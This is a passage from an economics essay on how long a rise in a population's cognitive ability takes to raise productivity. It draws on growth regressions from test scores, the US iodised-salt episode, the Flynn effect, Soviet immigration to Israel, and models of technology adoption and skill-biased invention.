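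The two sets of estimates therefore differ on the size of the benefit as well as its timing. The gap resembles the one between individual and national returns to IQ, and spillovers or other advantages that high-scoring countries share could explain both. Anyone who defends the 30 per cent estimate has to explain the large extra benefit, which the causality tests don't measure.

### Critics and newer data

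In the best-known objection, *America's Economic Future Does Not Hinge on PISA Scores*, Komatsu and Rappleye (2017) argued that Hanushek and Woessmann had compared scores with growth in roughly the same period, although pupils need decades to become a large part of the workforce. When Komatsu and Rappleye compared scores with growth in a later period, scores explained 11 per cent of the variation in growth, down from 57 per cent. In 2020 they added that the scores of working-age adults in PIAAC, the OECD's test of adult skills, explained at most 4 per cent of the differences in growth. They also wrote that they had received no response to their work.

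They are right about the mismatch, but their results don't show that skills have no effect. The share of variation that skills explain depends on what else affected growth as well as on how much skills mattered, so a real effect could explain little of the total in a period with a financial crisis or a commodity boom. Hanushek and Woessmann's test with early scores also addresses the timing objection directly, and it got the opposite result. *International school test scores and economic growth* (2008), a working paper that related growth only to earlier scores, falls between the two. It found a statistically significant effect, though substantially smaller than previous work had reported.

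More recent growth figures fit a permanent growth effect less well. *Test scores and economic growth* (Heller-Sahlgren and Jordahl, 2023) extended the comparison to 2016. Each standard deviation in scores still predicted 1.3 percentage points more annual growth, compared with 1.9 when the data ended in 2000. At the lower estimate, the 25-point reform would raise GDP by 19 per cent after 80 years instead of 30 per cent.

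The decline from 1.9 to 1.3 points a year suggests that high scores brought roughly no additional growth between 2000 and 2016, if the two calculations cover the same countries. An extra 1.9 points a year for 40 years adds up to 76 points, and 1.3 points a year for 56 years adds up to 73. A level effect would produce this pattern, with high-scoring countries pulling ahead for some decades and then keeping their lead. But the 2008 financial crisis may account for part of the pattern, and sixteen years is too short a period to settle whether this is a level effect. Heller-Sahlgren and Jordahl also say that their estimates do not prove causality.

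Other researchers have tried to measure the skills of workers instead of pupils. In *A new macroeconomic measure of human capital exploiting PISA and PIAAC*, the OECD economists Égert, de la Maisonneuve and Turner (2024) weight PISA scores and years of schooling by the size of each cohort. They find that the quality of education matters three to four times as much as the quantity, and that productivity responds only after a long lag. In the working-paper version, the potential gain is about as large as that from a comparable improvement in product market regulation, but it would take much longer to arrive.

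*The role of cognitive skills in economic development revisited* uses old test results and attendance records to estimate how many workers in 45 countries could have reached certain scores in 2005. The share of workers above 400 points, a basic level, raised national income, but the share above 600, a very high level, did not. Heller-Sahlgren and Jordahl found that economic growth was more strongly linked to top performers. A share of top performers 10 percentage points higher was associated with 0.87 percentage points of extra yearly growth, compared with 0.18 for the same difference in the share of pupils at the basic level.

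This disagreement affects the length of the delay. If output depends on most workers being competent, a country has to wait for most of the old workforce to retire. If it depends on a small number of excellent scientists and engineers, the country could benefit sooner, because an expanding research sector could hire mainly from the new cohorts. The 55-year simulation treats every worker alike, so it would not reflect this difference.

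### Reaching people already at work

Most of the wait in these calculations is demographic, and an intervention that made working adults more able would avoid it.

If the whole workforce gained the equivalent of 25 PISA points at once, Hanushek and Woessmann's growth estimate implies that GDP would be about 8 per cent higher after 15 years and 22 per cent higher after 40. With the school reform, GDP would be 0.5 per cent higher after 15 years and 7 per cent higher after 40. If we use the wage estimates instead, and assume that the gain raises the level of output rather than its growth rate, the immediate workforce-wide gain would raise output by 1.7 to 3.2 per cent at once and by the full 2.5 to 4.8 per cent once investment caught up.

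If a training programme or a new tool for adults reached a tenth of the workforce each year, half of all workers would have it after five years, whereas school reform takes 27.5 years to deliver half its gain. Employers would still have to buy equipment and reorganise jobs, but they could begin while the programme or tool was spreading, without waiting for a generation to retire.

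## Populations whose measured ability rose

The school-reform projections assume how much a more able generation adds to output and then calculate when the gain would arrive. A few countries have produced such a generation, and economists have followed its members into adulthood. The best-studied case is the United States after 1924, when grocers began selling iodized salt. Newborns' ability jumped within about two years, while schools, factories and laws carried on as before. This is the closest real event to an overnight rise in intelligence, although it affected only people who were not yet born.

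### Why iodised salt affects intelligence

The thyroid, a gland in the neck, needs iodine to make a hormone that regulates metabolism. Adults who get too little iodine can develop a goitre, a swelling of the gland that usually shrinks once they get enough. But if a mother lacks iodine early in pregnancy, her child's brain develops poorly, and iodine later in life does not repair the damage.

Before 1924, Americans' iodine intake depended mainly on where their food grew. Rain carries iodine from the sea to the topsoil over thousands of years, and the glaciers of the last ice age had removed that soil around the Great Lakes. People there and in north-western states such as Idaho often lacked iodine, while people near the coast rarely did.

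*The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2013) describes how quickly iodised salt spread in the United States. Doctors in Michigan who wanted to prevent goitre approached the state's salt producers, who could not afford to make a separate product for one state and decided to sell iodised salt everywhere. It reached shops in Michigan in May 1924, and Morton, the country's largest producer, sold it nationwide from that autumn. By 1930 it made up 89 per cent of Michigan's salt sales. The campaign's organisers may not have suspected any link between iodine and intelligence.

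The sudden introduction of iodised salt also caused overactive thyroids in some adults who had lacked iodine for decades. The condition can be fatal, and Feyrer and colleagues estimate that iodised salt caused at least 10,000 deaths between 1925 and 1942, mostly among older people.

### How large the gain was

To measure the effect on ability, Feyrer and colleagues mapped iodine deficiency using goitre rates from the First World War, when army doctors examined about 2.5 million drafted men and recorded rates for 151 areas. State rates ranged from 0.25 cases per 1,000 men in Florida to almost 27 in Idaho. The researchers estimated ability from the enlistment records of about 2.3 million white men born between 1920 and 1928, most of whom joined the army during the Second World War. If iodine affected ability, men born after 1924 in iodine-poor areas should have done better than slightly older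 men from the same areas, while iodine-rich areas should have shown no such improvement.

Every recruit took an aptitude test, but the surviving records rarely include the score. Feyrer and colleagues instead used assignment to the army's air forces, which for much of the war were entitled to a larger share of high scorers. In the quarter of areas with the most goitre, men born in 1925 and 1926 were 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points more likely to join the air forces than men born in 1924, after allowing for the change elsewhere. This is a large difference, since only 14 per cent of all recruits joined them. Men born in 1927 showed no clear advantage, but the air forces had lost their priority by the time these men enlisted.

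A simple model of the selection process converts these figures into IQ. In the model, a gain of 15 points would raise the chance of joining the air forces by 4.1 percentage points, and a gain of 30 points would raise it by only 6.5. Feyrer and colleagues acknowledge that the highest estimates are therefore implausibly large. The lowest corresponds to a gain of about 9 points. They settle on 15 points, partly because earlier research had found a difference of 13.5. The 13.5 figure, which Jones cites, comes mainly from simple comparisons between deficient and healthy groups.

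The 15-point estimate relies on older and weaker evidence, and the true gain could well be smaller. If the estimate is right, a quarter of Americans gained a full standard deviation and the national average rose by about 3.5 points.

### Effects on work and pay

Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues (2018), in *When It Rains It Pours*, looked for the economic effects in the censuses of 1950 to 1980. They compared people born from 1928 to 1931, when iodised salt was common, with people born from 1920 to 1923, and measured how the difference varied with the goitre rate in the state of birth. Income rose by an additional 11 per cent, and labour force participation by an additional 0.68 percentage points, in states at the 75th percentile for goitre compared with states at the 25th. Among people who worked, the share who did so for at least 40 weeks a year rose by an additional 0.9 points.

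Most of the change was among young women:

| Effect on women | 1950 and 1960 censuses (ages 19 to 40) | 1970 and 1980 censuses (ages 39 to 60) |
|---|---|---|
| In the labour force | +2.2 points | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Worked at least 40 weeks, among those who worked | +2.9 points | +0.3 points, not significant |
| Income, counting women who had none | +24% | +6% |

Men's employment didn't change significantly, probably because nearly all of them already worked. The women who benefited stayed in school only about two weeks longer, so extra education cannot explain much of the gain. They also married about three months later, to better-educated men with higher incomes. Adhvaryu and colleagues suggest that the women's families were later rich enough for some of the women to stop working, though other women may have caught up.

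Most of the measured 11 per cent rise in income comes from additional people at work. The figure includes people with no income, whom an ordinary percentage calculation can't handle, so Adhvaryu and colleagues used a formula that behaves like a logarithm for large incomes and equals zero for an income of zero. A 1 per cent pay rise adds 0.01 to the result, but going from no income to $12,000 a year adds about 10. If 0.7 per cent of people make that move, average income appears to rise by 7 per cent. Among those who worked, income rose by about 1 per cent for both sexes. Together with the rise in employment, this suggests that average income in dollars rose by closer to 2 per cent.

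The 1 per cent is the relevant figure for productivity, since additional workers raise both output and hours. It is surprisingly low, because Feyrer and colleagues' results suggest that a difference in goitre of this size should correspond to 7 to 15 IQ points, and ordinary wage studies would then predict 7 to 15 per cent more pay. The upper end of the margin of error on Adhvaryu and colleagues' estimate for all men is only about 6 per cent.

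The rise in IQ may have been smaller than 15 points, or employers may pay workers partly for how they rank against others. The more able young workers may also have made their older colleagues more productive, which would have raised the pay of both groups and left little difference between them. The study can't separate these explanations, but the first two would mean that the wage estimates in earlier sections overstate what a country gains.

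### What comparisons between cohorts miss

Both studies measure differences between groups of people, so they cannot detect a gain that everyone shares equally. If abler engineers from Michigan had invented machines that raised pay by 5 per cent across the country, people born in Florida in 1920 would have gained as much as people born in Michigan in 1930, and Adhvaryu and colleagues' method would have put the effect of iodine at zero. Their equation has a separate term for each combination of birth year and census year, and these terms absorb any change that the whole country shares. They therefore remove much of what the redesign view is about, such as new ways of organising work that spread from firm to firm.

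Studies of a cohort can also overstate the gain to the country. The air forces needed a certain number of men, so each additional recruit from Michigan took a place that somebody else would have had. Abler workers may likewise have taken better jobs that would have gone to other people. Researchers would then find a gain for the cohort even if the country produced no more than before.

These comparisons cannot show the timing of a national effect either. The women in the table were twenty years older in the later censuses, and their participation changed with their age and family income. The apparent early benefit and its later fading therefore do not indicate how fast the economy adjusted.

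The expected effect is too small to detect in national productivity figures. If productivity rises with pay, at 1 per cent per IQ point, a rise of 3.5 points would eventually make the average worker about 3.5 per cent more productive. The first babies to benefit started work in about 1945, and their generation and later ones made up the whole workforce by about 1985. Over those forty years, the gain would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, too little to separate from the effects of the end of a world war and two oil crises.

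### Results from other countries

Switzerland began iodising salt in 1922, two years before the United States. Adhvaryu and colleagues report that Dimitra Politi, who also worked on the American study, found higher incomes and a small increase in schooling in Switzerland. In Tanzania, a programme gave iodised oil to mothers, reaching some districts later than others. Feyrer and colleagues cite research in which the children of treated mothers completed about a third of a year more schooling, with larger gains for girls.

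The evidence from China is more mixed. In *A Bit of Salt, a Trace of Life*, Deng and Lindeboom (2019) used rural children's mathematics and vocabulary scores to study the national programme that began in October 1994. They associated a difference of 12 percentage points in the earlier goitre rate with a 15 per cent improvement in girls' scores, but found no significant effect for boys. The American study, which covered only men, found gains in their ability.

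Deng and Lindeboom explain this by suggesting that many Chinese parents favour sons and had already given extra help to boys who were behind. In their account, parents turned to other skills when iodine made that help less necessary. Boys did improve on measures of non-cognitive skills. Girls' scores rose most in the regions with the strongest preference for sons. If they are right, families can offset part of a biological gain long before the children start work.

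It is too early to look for the effect on China's output. The oldest people who benefited before birth are now about 31, and they and younger cohorts will not make up half of the workforce until the mid-2030s. India banned the sale of non-iodised salt for human consumption in 2006, so the first children born under the ban are only now reaching working age.

Other changes in children's health besides iodine also affect ability. Joseph Ferrie, Karen Rolf and Werner Troesken used the same American enlistment records to study lead, which dissolves from old pipes into drinking water. According to Feyrer and colleagues, they found that recruits with more exposure to lead had lower test scores. Feyrer and colleagues also cite Hoyt Bleakley's finding that removing hookworm, a parasite, from the American South raised the affected children's education and later incomes. The lead study supports the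 idea that cleaner water can make a population more able, but test scores alone don't show whether output rises.

### The Flynn effect

A much larger rise in ability had no single cause. Average IQ scores in rich countries rose by roughly 2 to 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *Is the Test Score Decline Responsible for the Productivity Growth Decline?* (Bishop, 1989) cites American data in which people aged 16 to 48 gained about 3.5 points a decade from the early 1930s to the early 1950s, and 2.8 a decade over the next quarter-century. Feyrer and colleagues estimate that iodised salt accounts for about one decade's worth of the American rise.

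Growth did not visibly speed up as scores rose. American TFP outside farming grew by 2 per cent a year between 1948 and 1965, but by only 0.2 per cent a year between 1973 and 1987. At first sight, this suggests that intelligence does little for productivity, or that the delay is extremely long.

A steady rise in ability adds the same amount to growth every year, so growth would accelerate only when the rise began or became faster. If each IQ point raises pay by 1 per cent, a gain of 3 points a decade adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. American pupils' scores had already been rising for about fifty years by 1967, so there is no earlier period without the Flynn effect to compare with the post-war decades. Fifty years of gains at that rate would make workers only about 15 per cent more productive, whereas growth of 1.5 per cent a year doubles output over the same period.

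Bishop estimated how much of American growth came from changes in workers' measured ability. In a 1971 survey of male heads of household, workers who scored one standard deviation higher on a short test earned about 21 per cent more than others with the same schooling, after a correction for the test's unreliability. Bishop then used old school test results, mostly from Iowa, to estimate each cohort's ability at 17, and averaged these estimates, weighting each cohort by its share of national pay.

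On this calculation, better academic achievement raised the quality of American labour by 0.40 to 0.45 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, or about 11 per cent in total. Economists who study the sources of growth had already attributed roughly half of that to longer schooling. They did not count the other half separately, so it was included in TFP growth, which means the gains from rising ability were probably in the statistics all along.

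### When American pupils' scores fell

Around 1967, older American pupils' test scores began to fall. By 1980, pupils finishing high school were about one and a quarter school years behind those of 1967. Productivity growth slowed in almost the same years, and some economists wondered whether the schools were to blame.

Bishop answered that the timing was wrong. Teenagers earned only about 2 per cent of all wages, so a fall in their ability could hardly affect national productivity at once. The table gives his estimates of how far ability fell short of the level it would have reached if the earlier rise had continued.

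| Year | Shortfall among 17-year-olds (standard deviations) | Shortfall across the workforce (standard deviations) | Resulting loss of labour quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 1980 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 1.3% |
| 1990 (projected) | 0.42 | 0.19 | 3.6% |
| 2010 (projected) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 6.7% |

The shortfall among school-leavers was largest around 1980, but the loss across the workforce was still growing thirty years later, even though Bishop assumed that schools would quickly improve again. In the 1970s the fall in scores explained less than a tenth of the otherwise unexplained slowdown in productivity growth. Workers' average ability kept rising in those years because the people retiring were less able than those replacing them.

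This is the same slow cohort replacement as in the school-reform projections, applied to an actual change in scores. The delay is again derived from workers' ages, not from output data. Bishop's figures for 1990 and 2010 are forecasts, and they are hard to check because many other things affected American productivity in between.

### Ability that followed the economy

The Flynn effect may also have raised productivity less than a general rise in intelligence would have. Scores rose most on tests of abstract reasoning, and much less on tests of vocabulary and other knowledge. If people mainly got better at abstract reasoning, they would have improved little at jobs that depend on other abilities.

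Sweden has unusually good data on changes in measured ability because nearly all young men took the same tests when they enlisted for military service. Hermo, Päällysaho and colleagues (2022), in *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills*, linked the results to tax records. The average man born in 1975 scored 4.4 percentile points higher in logical reasoning (about 1.7 IQ points) than the average man born in 1962, but 2.9 percentile points lower in vocabulary (about 1.1 IQ points).

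By the same study's estimates, employers paid a much higher premium for reasoning than for the other skill, so the net effect of the two changes on pay was positive. It raised pay by only about 1.5 per cent over thirteen years of births, or roughly 0.1 per cent a year, which is too little to notice in Sweden's growth rate.

Hermo and colleagues mainly wanted to know why the two skills moved in opposite directions. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, they point out that better health and nutrition can hardly explain such large gains in a country that was already rich and healthy. They propose that parents, schools and pupils have limited time and give more of it to the skills that pay best. Between the 1962 and 1975 cohorts, the premium for vocabulary fell from a third of the premium for reasoning to less than a quarter.

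The model estimates that if both premiums had stayed the same, reasoning scores would have risen by 2.8 percentile points instead of 4.4, and vocabulary scores would have risen by 3.0 instead of falling. Changes in what employers pay for therefore account for 37 per cent of the rise in reasoning. This result depends on the assumption that other influences, such as health, improved both skills in proportion over the long run.

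The World Economic Forum's *Can economic reasoning play a role in cognitive science?* attributes this third of the rise to changes in workplace tasks, which goes a little further than the evidence, because Hermo and colleagues measured pay for skills, not tasks. They also found that occupations that rely more on analysis had grown at the expense of those that rely more on knowledge, that parents of younger children valued reasoning more, and that school curricula had shifted toward reasoning. They describe the evidence on occupations as only suggestive.

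Economic growth probably raised scores in other ways. Bishop compares Americans born around 1900 with those born fifty years later. The share born on a farm fell from 42 to 11 per cent, the average number of siblings fell from 4.8 to 3.3, and fathers' schooling rose from 6.9 to 10.7 years. Some of the association between rising scores and rising output must therefore reflect the effect of output on scores.

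The Flynn effect is a poor guide to the delay. Where employers' demand for reasoning encouraged families and schools to teach it, the jobs came before the ability, so there was less need to wait for anyone to redesign the work. Iodised salt raised ability regardless of what employers wanted, which is closer to an overnight rise in ability, and it increased the income of people who worked by only about 1 per cent.

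## How employers respond when skilled workers become plentiful

Unlike iodised salt or better schools, migration can bring in skilled adults within months. The main modern example is the movement of Soviet Jews to Israel after 1989. Because the immigrants were already adults, the remaining delays came from employers, officials and the immigrants' own difficulties in a new country. The migration was not quite equivalent to an overnight rise in intelligence, because it added workers instead of making existing ones abler, and the immigrants had to learn Hebrew.

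### A sudden supply of engineers

The Soviet Union lifted its restrictions on Jewish emigration in the last months of 1989, while the United States was making it harder for Soviet Jews to settle there. Israel accepts every Jewish immigrant, so it did not select the newcomers for their skills. More than 330,000 arrived in 1990 and 1991. *On the Wage Growth of Immigrants* (Eckstein and Weiss, 2004) reports that this increased Israel's population by 7.6 per cent in two years. By 1997 about 710,000 people had come, increasing the working-age population by 15 per cent.

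About 60 per cent of the early arrivals had some college education, compared with about 30 per cent of native Israeli Jews. Among those who came by the end of 1993, 57,400 described themselves as engineers. Israel had 30,200 working engineers in 1989, so it would have had nearly three times as many if all the immigrant engineers had found work in their field. Another 12,200 immigrants were doctors, in a country that had 15,600.

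Israeli employers had not asked for these skilled workers and had little time to prepare for them. In Sweden, by contrast, demand for reasoning skills came before some of the rise in reasoning scores.

### Equipment for the new workers

At first, most of the immigrants did not work. In 1990, only 32 per cent of the men and 19 per cent of the women were in the labour force, and about half of those had no job. By 1992 they were as likely as native Israelis to be in the labour force, and by 1995 unemployment among the men had fallen to 7 per cent.

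As the new workers found jobs, more people had to share the same machines. Capital per worker in manufacturing fell by about 10 per cent between 1990 and 1992. It returned to its 1990 level by 1995 and then grew quickly.

*Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel*, by Cohen and Hsieh (2000), explains the recovery with the standard growth model. When labour became plentiful, each machine became more profitable, so firms had a reason to buy more. Yearly investment in machinery and equipment rose from 11 per cent of the existing stock in 1989 to 19 per cent in 1994. Israelis borrowed most of the money abroad, which evidently made the adjustment much faster than in a closed economy, where half of it takes about 14 years.

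Cohen and Hsieh found that native workers' wages, corrected for technological progress, also fell by about 20 per cent between 1989 and 1991 and fully recovered by 1997. Immigration probably caused less than half of the fall, because wages fell by almost 8 per cent when they simulated the immigrants' arrival alone. They could match the actual figures only by adding a burst of productivity growth that outpaced wages in the same years.

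So in a country that can borrow abroad, a shortage of equipment delays the full gain from a larger workforce by roughly five to seven years. A similarly large overnight rise in ability should involve no longer a delay, since hundreds of thousands of people would not need to find first jobs.

### From production jobs to laboratories

Skilled work took longer to find. In 1990, 54 per cent of employed immigrants worked in manufacturing, construction or unskilled manual labour, about twice the share among native Jews. Three years later, nearly 94 per cent of the recent immigrants in manufacturing firms were still production workers.

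The table uses Eckstein and Weiss's figures for immigrant men with at least 16 years of schooling. It gives the share of those in the labour force who worked as managers, engineers, doctors, professors or other well-paid professionals.

| Years since arrival | Aged 25 to 40 on arrival | Aged 41 to 55 on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 16% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% |
| 3 | 32% | 21% |
| 4 | 34% | 24% |
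| 5 to 10 | 44% | 30% |

Many never recovered their old position. Of all the men who came in 1990 and 1991, including the less educated, 59 per cent had held jobs of this kind in the Soviet Union, and 19 per cent held them in Israel in the late 1990s.

Pay climbed just as slowly. When the immigrants arrived, their foreign schooling and experience earned them nothing extra, so an engineer and a labourer started on about the same wage. Over the next ten years, the wages of the most educated grew by 8 per cent a year. Eckstein and Weiss attribute 3.4 percentage points of that to employers paying more for the skills immigrants brought with them, 1.1 to moves into better occupations and 1.5 to work experience gained in Israel. Most of the rest was general wage growth. They estimate that even in the long run, a year of foreign schooling adds only 2.7 per cent to an immigrant's pay, while a year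 of schooling adds 6.9 per cent to a native's.

In manufacturing firms, the share of immigrant employees who worked as scientists rose from 4.3 per cent in 1993 to 9.8 per cent in 1997, and the share in production jobs fell to about 82 per cent. The immigrants also moved between firms. In 1993 they were most common in firms that had paid low wages before the immigration wave and in industries whose workers had little schooling. By 1997 that pattern had faded, and makers of electronic components employed an unusually large share of them.

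Cohen and Hsieh conclude that the immigration hardly changed the relative supply of skilled labour because so many graduates did manual work. This would explain why the pay advantage of educated Israelis did not shrink. An extra year of schooling raised a native man's pay by about 9.3 per cent in the 1980s and by 10 per cent in the 1990s, although an influx of graduates should have lowered the figure. Other economists think that demand for skill was rising worldwide and absorbed the newcomers. Both explanations may be partly true, but the job records directly support the first. Across occupations, the number of immigrants who had done a job in the Soviet Union was almost unrelated to the number who did it in Israel in 1994.

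### What happened to productivity

Output per worker in Israeli manufacturing fluctuated without a clear trend in the early 1990s, then rose steadily from 1995. High-technology industries grew most. The immigrants were almost twice as likely as natives to work in manufacturing. The steady rise began just as equipment had caught up and engineers were leaving the production line. This looks like a delay of about five years followed by a large gain.

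Comparisons between firms do not support that explanation. In 1993 and 1997, Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics asked the manufacturers in its annual survey how many recent immigrants they employed. Among firms with similar equipment, materials and research spending, those where immigrants made up ten percentage points more of the workforce produced about 0.2 per cent more per worker. That difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out anything above 0.8 per cent. Firms whose immigrant share grew faster between the surveys had, if anything, slower productivity growth, though this pattern disappeared among firms that stayed in the survey throughout.

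Even the full benefit of the immigrants' education would have been hard to detect in these results. The men who came in 1990 and 1991 had about 1.8 more years of schooling than Israeli men. If schooling raised their productivity as much as it does for natives, they would be about 13 per cent more productive. Labour contributed about 0.3 of output in these firms, and materials and equipment the rest, so a rise of ten percentage points in the immigrant share of a firm's workforce would raise output per worker by only about 0.4 per cent. The firm data cannot rule out a gain that small, but they do count against large extra benefits, such as immigrants making their native colleagues much more productive.

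The results also differed by industry. In low-technology industries, firms with more immigrants were clearly less productive. In high-technology industries they tended to be more productive, but the size of this effect depended heavily on which firms were included. Even employing immigrants as scientists was associated with lower productivity in low-technology firms. Skilled people may be of little use, or even a burden, in firms with no suitable work for them. Alternatively, struggling firms may have hired immigrants because they were cheap to employ.

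Like the comparisons of birth cohorts in the iodine studies, comparisons between firms miss any gain that all the firms share. A comparison between whole industries should pick up ideas that spread among direct competitors, but it showed no sign of them, and it would still miss ideas that spread beyond an industry. The detailed workforce figures also stop in 1997, when more than half of the highly educated immigrants had not yet found a professional job.

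### A more favourable reading

Razin (2018), in *Israel's Immigration Story*, gives the wave much more credit, arguing that it raised productivity, with help from the boom in information technology, and changed the whole economy. He notes that earlier waves of immigration to Israel also came with heavy investment. The country's capital stock, excluding housing, grew by 7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2001, compared with 3.1 per cent a year from 1983 to 1989. The immigrants also did well in the end, with labour income about 5 per cent above the national average over 1990 to 2011, after adjusting for household size.

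Razin's growth figures are less encouraging. Output per head grew by 2.5 per cent a year from 1990 to 2001, which he himself calls meagre. It had grown by 3.1 per cent a year in the seven years before the wave, and it grew by 1.9 per cent a year in the six years after 2001. The rise in manufacturing productivity did not extend to the rest of the economy, where output per worker barely changed after 1993. American manufacturing productivity growth also sped up, from 2.8 per cent a year in the 1980s to 4.7 per cent in the 1990s, without any comparable wave of engineers. Israel's factories may simply have shared in a worldwide improvement.

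Razin also cites Cohen and Hsieh for the view that rising productivity protected the pay of educated Israelis, but Cohen and Hsieh themselves explained this by the immigrants working below their skill level. The two explanations imply different delays. If rising productivity created enough work for the graduates, the economy absorbed a large supply of skill within a few years. If the graduates were in manual jobs, the economy had not yet used most of their skill, and the 1990s are an example of how long that delay can last.

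### Language, licences and too few suitable jobs

Some of the delay in Israel would not arise if a country's own people became more intelligent, because they would already speak the language and hold the right qualifications.

Language mattered a great deal for skilled workers. *Language-Skill Complementarity* (Berman, Lang and Siniver, 2000) used a 1994 survey of 348 immigrant men and 603 native men in the same workplaces. The men were programmers, computer technicians, construction workers and petrol station attendants. Each immigrant reported his pay and how well he knew Hebrew, both at the time of the survey and when he started the job. Comparing each man with his earlier self avoids the common mistake of crediting language with the higher pay of people who are abler and therefore also learn languages faster.

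Among programmers and technicians, immigrants' pay grew about three percentage points a year faster than natives' pay. Better Hebrew explained between two thirds and three quarters of this faster growth. Immigrant construction workers and petrol station attendants did not catch up with natives, and learning Hebrew made no detectable difference to their pay. So Hebrew was valuable mainly because it let people use technical skills they already had. Everything else, including any changes that employers made, accounts for the remaining quarter to a third of the catching up. But Berman and colleagues studied people who already had a job in their field, and could not measure how long others waited for one.

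Doctors also faced a legal barrier. Israel tightened its licensing procedures for immigrant doctors after 1988, just before the wave of immigration arrived, according to Shuval's *Credentialling immigrant physicians in Israel*. *Doctors without Borders?* (Kugler and Sauer, 2005) compared doctors whom the rules had assigned to different retraining requirements. It found that getting a licence raised earnings substantially, and that the doctors with the best earning prospects were less likely to get one. The rules therefore kept some capable people out of medicine, at least for a time.

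The gap between the two age groups in the table is further evidence that much of the delay came from the engineers' own circumstances. Older and younger engineers faced the same employers with the same equipment, so if firms' need to reorganise had been the only obstacle, both groups should have moved up at a similar pace. Older people learn languages more slowly and have fewer years left to benefit from retraining, though some employers may also have preferred younger applicants.

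A more intelligent native population would share one of the immigrants' obstacles, the shortage of suitable jobs. Israel had about 30,000 engineering jobs, so nearly 88,000 engineers could not all work as engineers until firms created more, however good their Hebrew. Cohen and Hsieh found that educated workers became more common within nearly all of 191 industries, often in jobs that did not need their education. Skill-intensive industries did not expand much relative to others.

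Many immigrants needed five to ten years to reach skilled work. That is probably too long an estimate for natives, because it includes the time immigrants spent on language and licences. But it may be too short in another respect, because Israeli firms already knew what engineers do and only needed to create more engineering posts. If everyone became better at reasoning, the best use of the new ability might be work that no firm had yet organised.

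### Adopting new technology faster

A larger supply of skilled workers can also change which technologies firms use. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), Nelson and Phelps argued that educated people understand new technology more easily, so a country with more of them adopts it sooner. On this view, education raises productivity partly by helping firms change their methods faster, as well as by making people better at using the old ones.

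A simple calculation shows what this could mean for the delay. Let *T* be the productivity of the best technology available in the world and *A* the productivity of the technology that a country's firms actually use. Each year, firms close a fraction *c* of the gap:

*dA/dt* = *c*(*T* − *A*)

If *T* grows at a steady rate *g*, *A* settles at a constant fraction of *T*, equal to *c*/(*c* + *g*). If *g* is 1.5 per cent and firms close 5 per cent of the gap each year, they settle at 77 per cent of the best level. If a more able workforce lets them close 10 per cent a year, they settle at 87 per cent, and productivity ends up 13 per cent higher. Half of that gain arrives in about six years.

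In this calculation, faster adoption raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. If no new technology appeared (*g* = 0), firms would eventually catch up completely at either speed, and the extra ability would make no lasting difference. A country already using the best technology would gain little from faster adoption and would have to invent more instead.

### Inventing technology for skilled workers

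Nelson and Phelps's argument is about existing technology. Acemoglu (1998), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, asked how a larger supply of skilled workers affects invention. In his model, skilled and unskilled workers use different machines, and firms pay for research because a successful inventor can sell a new machine to many users at little extra cost.

When the number of skilled workers suddenly rises, employers at first use the same machines as before. Skilled workers are less scarce, so their pay falls relative to that of unskilled workers. The goods they make also become cheaper, which makes machines for producing those goods less valuable. But more people can now use such machines, so inventors can sell more of them. For realistic parameter values, the larger market matters more than the cheaper goods, and research shifts towards machines for skilled workers. As these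 machines improve, skilled workers become more productive and their relative pay rises again.

Their pay can even end up above its starting point. In the long run, a 1 per cent rise in the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers changes the pay premium for skill by about η per cent, where

η = *βρ*²/(1 − *ρ*) − (1 − *βρ*)

Here *ρ* describes how easily buyers switch between the goods made by the two groups, and *β* is the percentage by which an industry's output rises when it employs 1 per cent more workers. The first term is the effect of the new machines, and the second is the ordinary effect of skill becoming less scarce.

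Acemoglu compared the model with the United States, where the ratio of college graduates to high-school graduates rose by about half between 1971 and 1979, while the premium for a college education fell by about 10 per cent. By 1987 the premium was about 2 per cent above its 1971 level. With *β* at 0.35 and *ρ* at 0.75, the model produces a fall of 11 per cent, then a rise to 2.5 per cent above the starting level.

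The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small change in *ρ* changes the result a lot. The formula leaves the premium about 7 per cent below its starting point if *ρ* is 0.70, and puts it about 17 per cent above if *ρ* is 0.80. Acemoglu calls the numbers purely illustrative. Computers were also spreading through American offices in these years, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the number of graduates.

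Demand for skilled workers also took about a decade to respond in an earlier episode. American high-school enrolment and graduation rates doubled in the 1910s, and the pay advantage of white-collar workers fell sharply. In the 1920s the supply of high-school graduates grew even faster, yet the advantage rose slightly. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz concluded that demand for these graduates must have grown quickly, probably because of new office technology and new industries such as electrical machinery.

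These figures measure relative pay, so they don't show that total output rose faster. In the model, growth slows while the economy adjusts. Research has diminishing returns, so extra research on machines for skilled workers adds less to growth than the economy loses by doing less research on machines for everyone else. A country could therefore have a more skilled workforce and slower productivity growth for some years, even if nobody made a mistake.

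Even if a government announced that today's ten-year-olds were much abler than their parents, firms would have little reason to invent machines for them until those children were about to start work. An inventor who develops a machine long before there are workers to use it risks having a competitor improve on it before the market has grown.

### Small markets and poor countries

How much new technology inventors develop for skilled workers depends on the size of the market they sell to. Israel had fewer than five million people in 1989. Even if every immigrant engineer had found engineering work at once, the extra customers would have added little to the sales of companies that sell machines and software worldwide. Israeli firms could adopt technology for skilled workers that already existed elsewhere, but the immigration was too small to cause much new invention abroad. If ability rose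 across the United States or the whole world, the effect on invention should be much larger.

Poor countries have a further disadvantage. Acemoglu considers the case where these countries do not protect patents, so inventors cannot sell new technology to firms there. The inventors then design their machines only for the workforces of rich countries. If a poor country doubles its number of secondary-school graduates, nobody develops tools suited to them, and the pay for their skills can fall without recovering.

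Lant Pritchett observed that schooling can expand without economic growth. Hanushek and Woessmann's test scores suggest one explanation, that pupils learned little. In that case the workforce has no new ability for employers to use, and the remedy is better teaching. Another possible explanation is that pupils did learn but found no suitable technology or jobs. The country could then still benefit from their ability, but only if somebody invested in work that used it, as foreign lenders and high-technology firms did in Israel.

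## Why steam and electricity took decades to raise productivity

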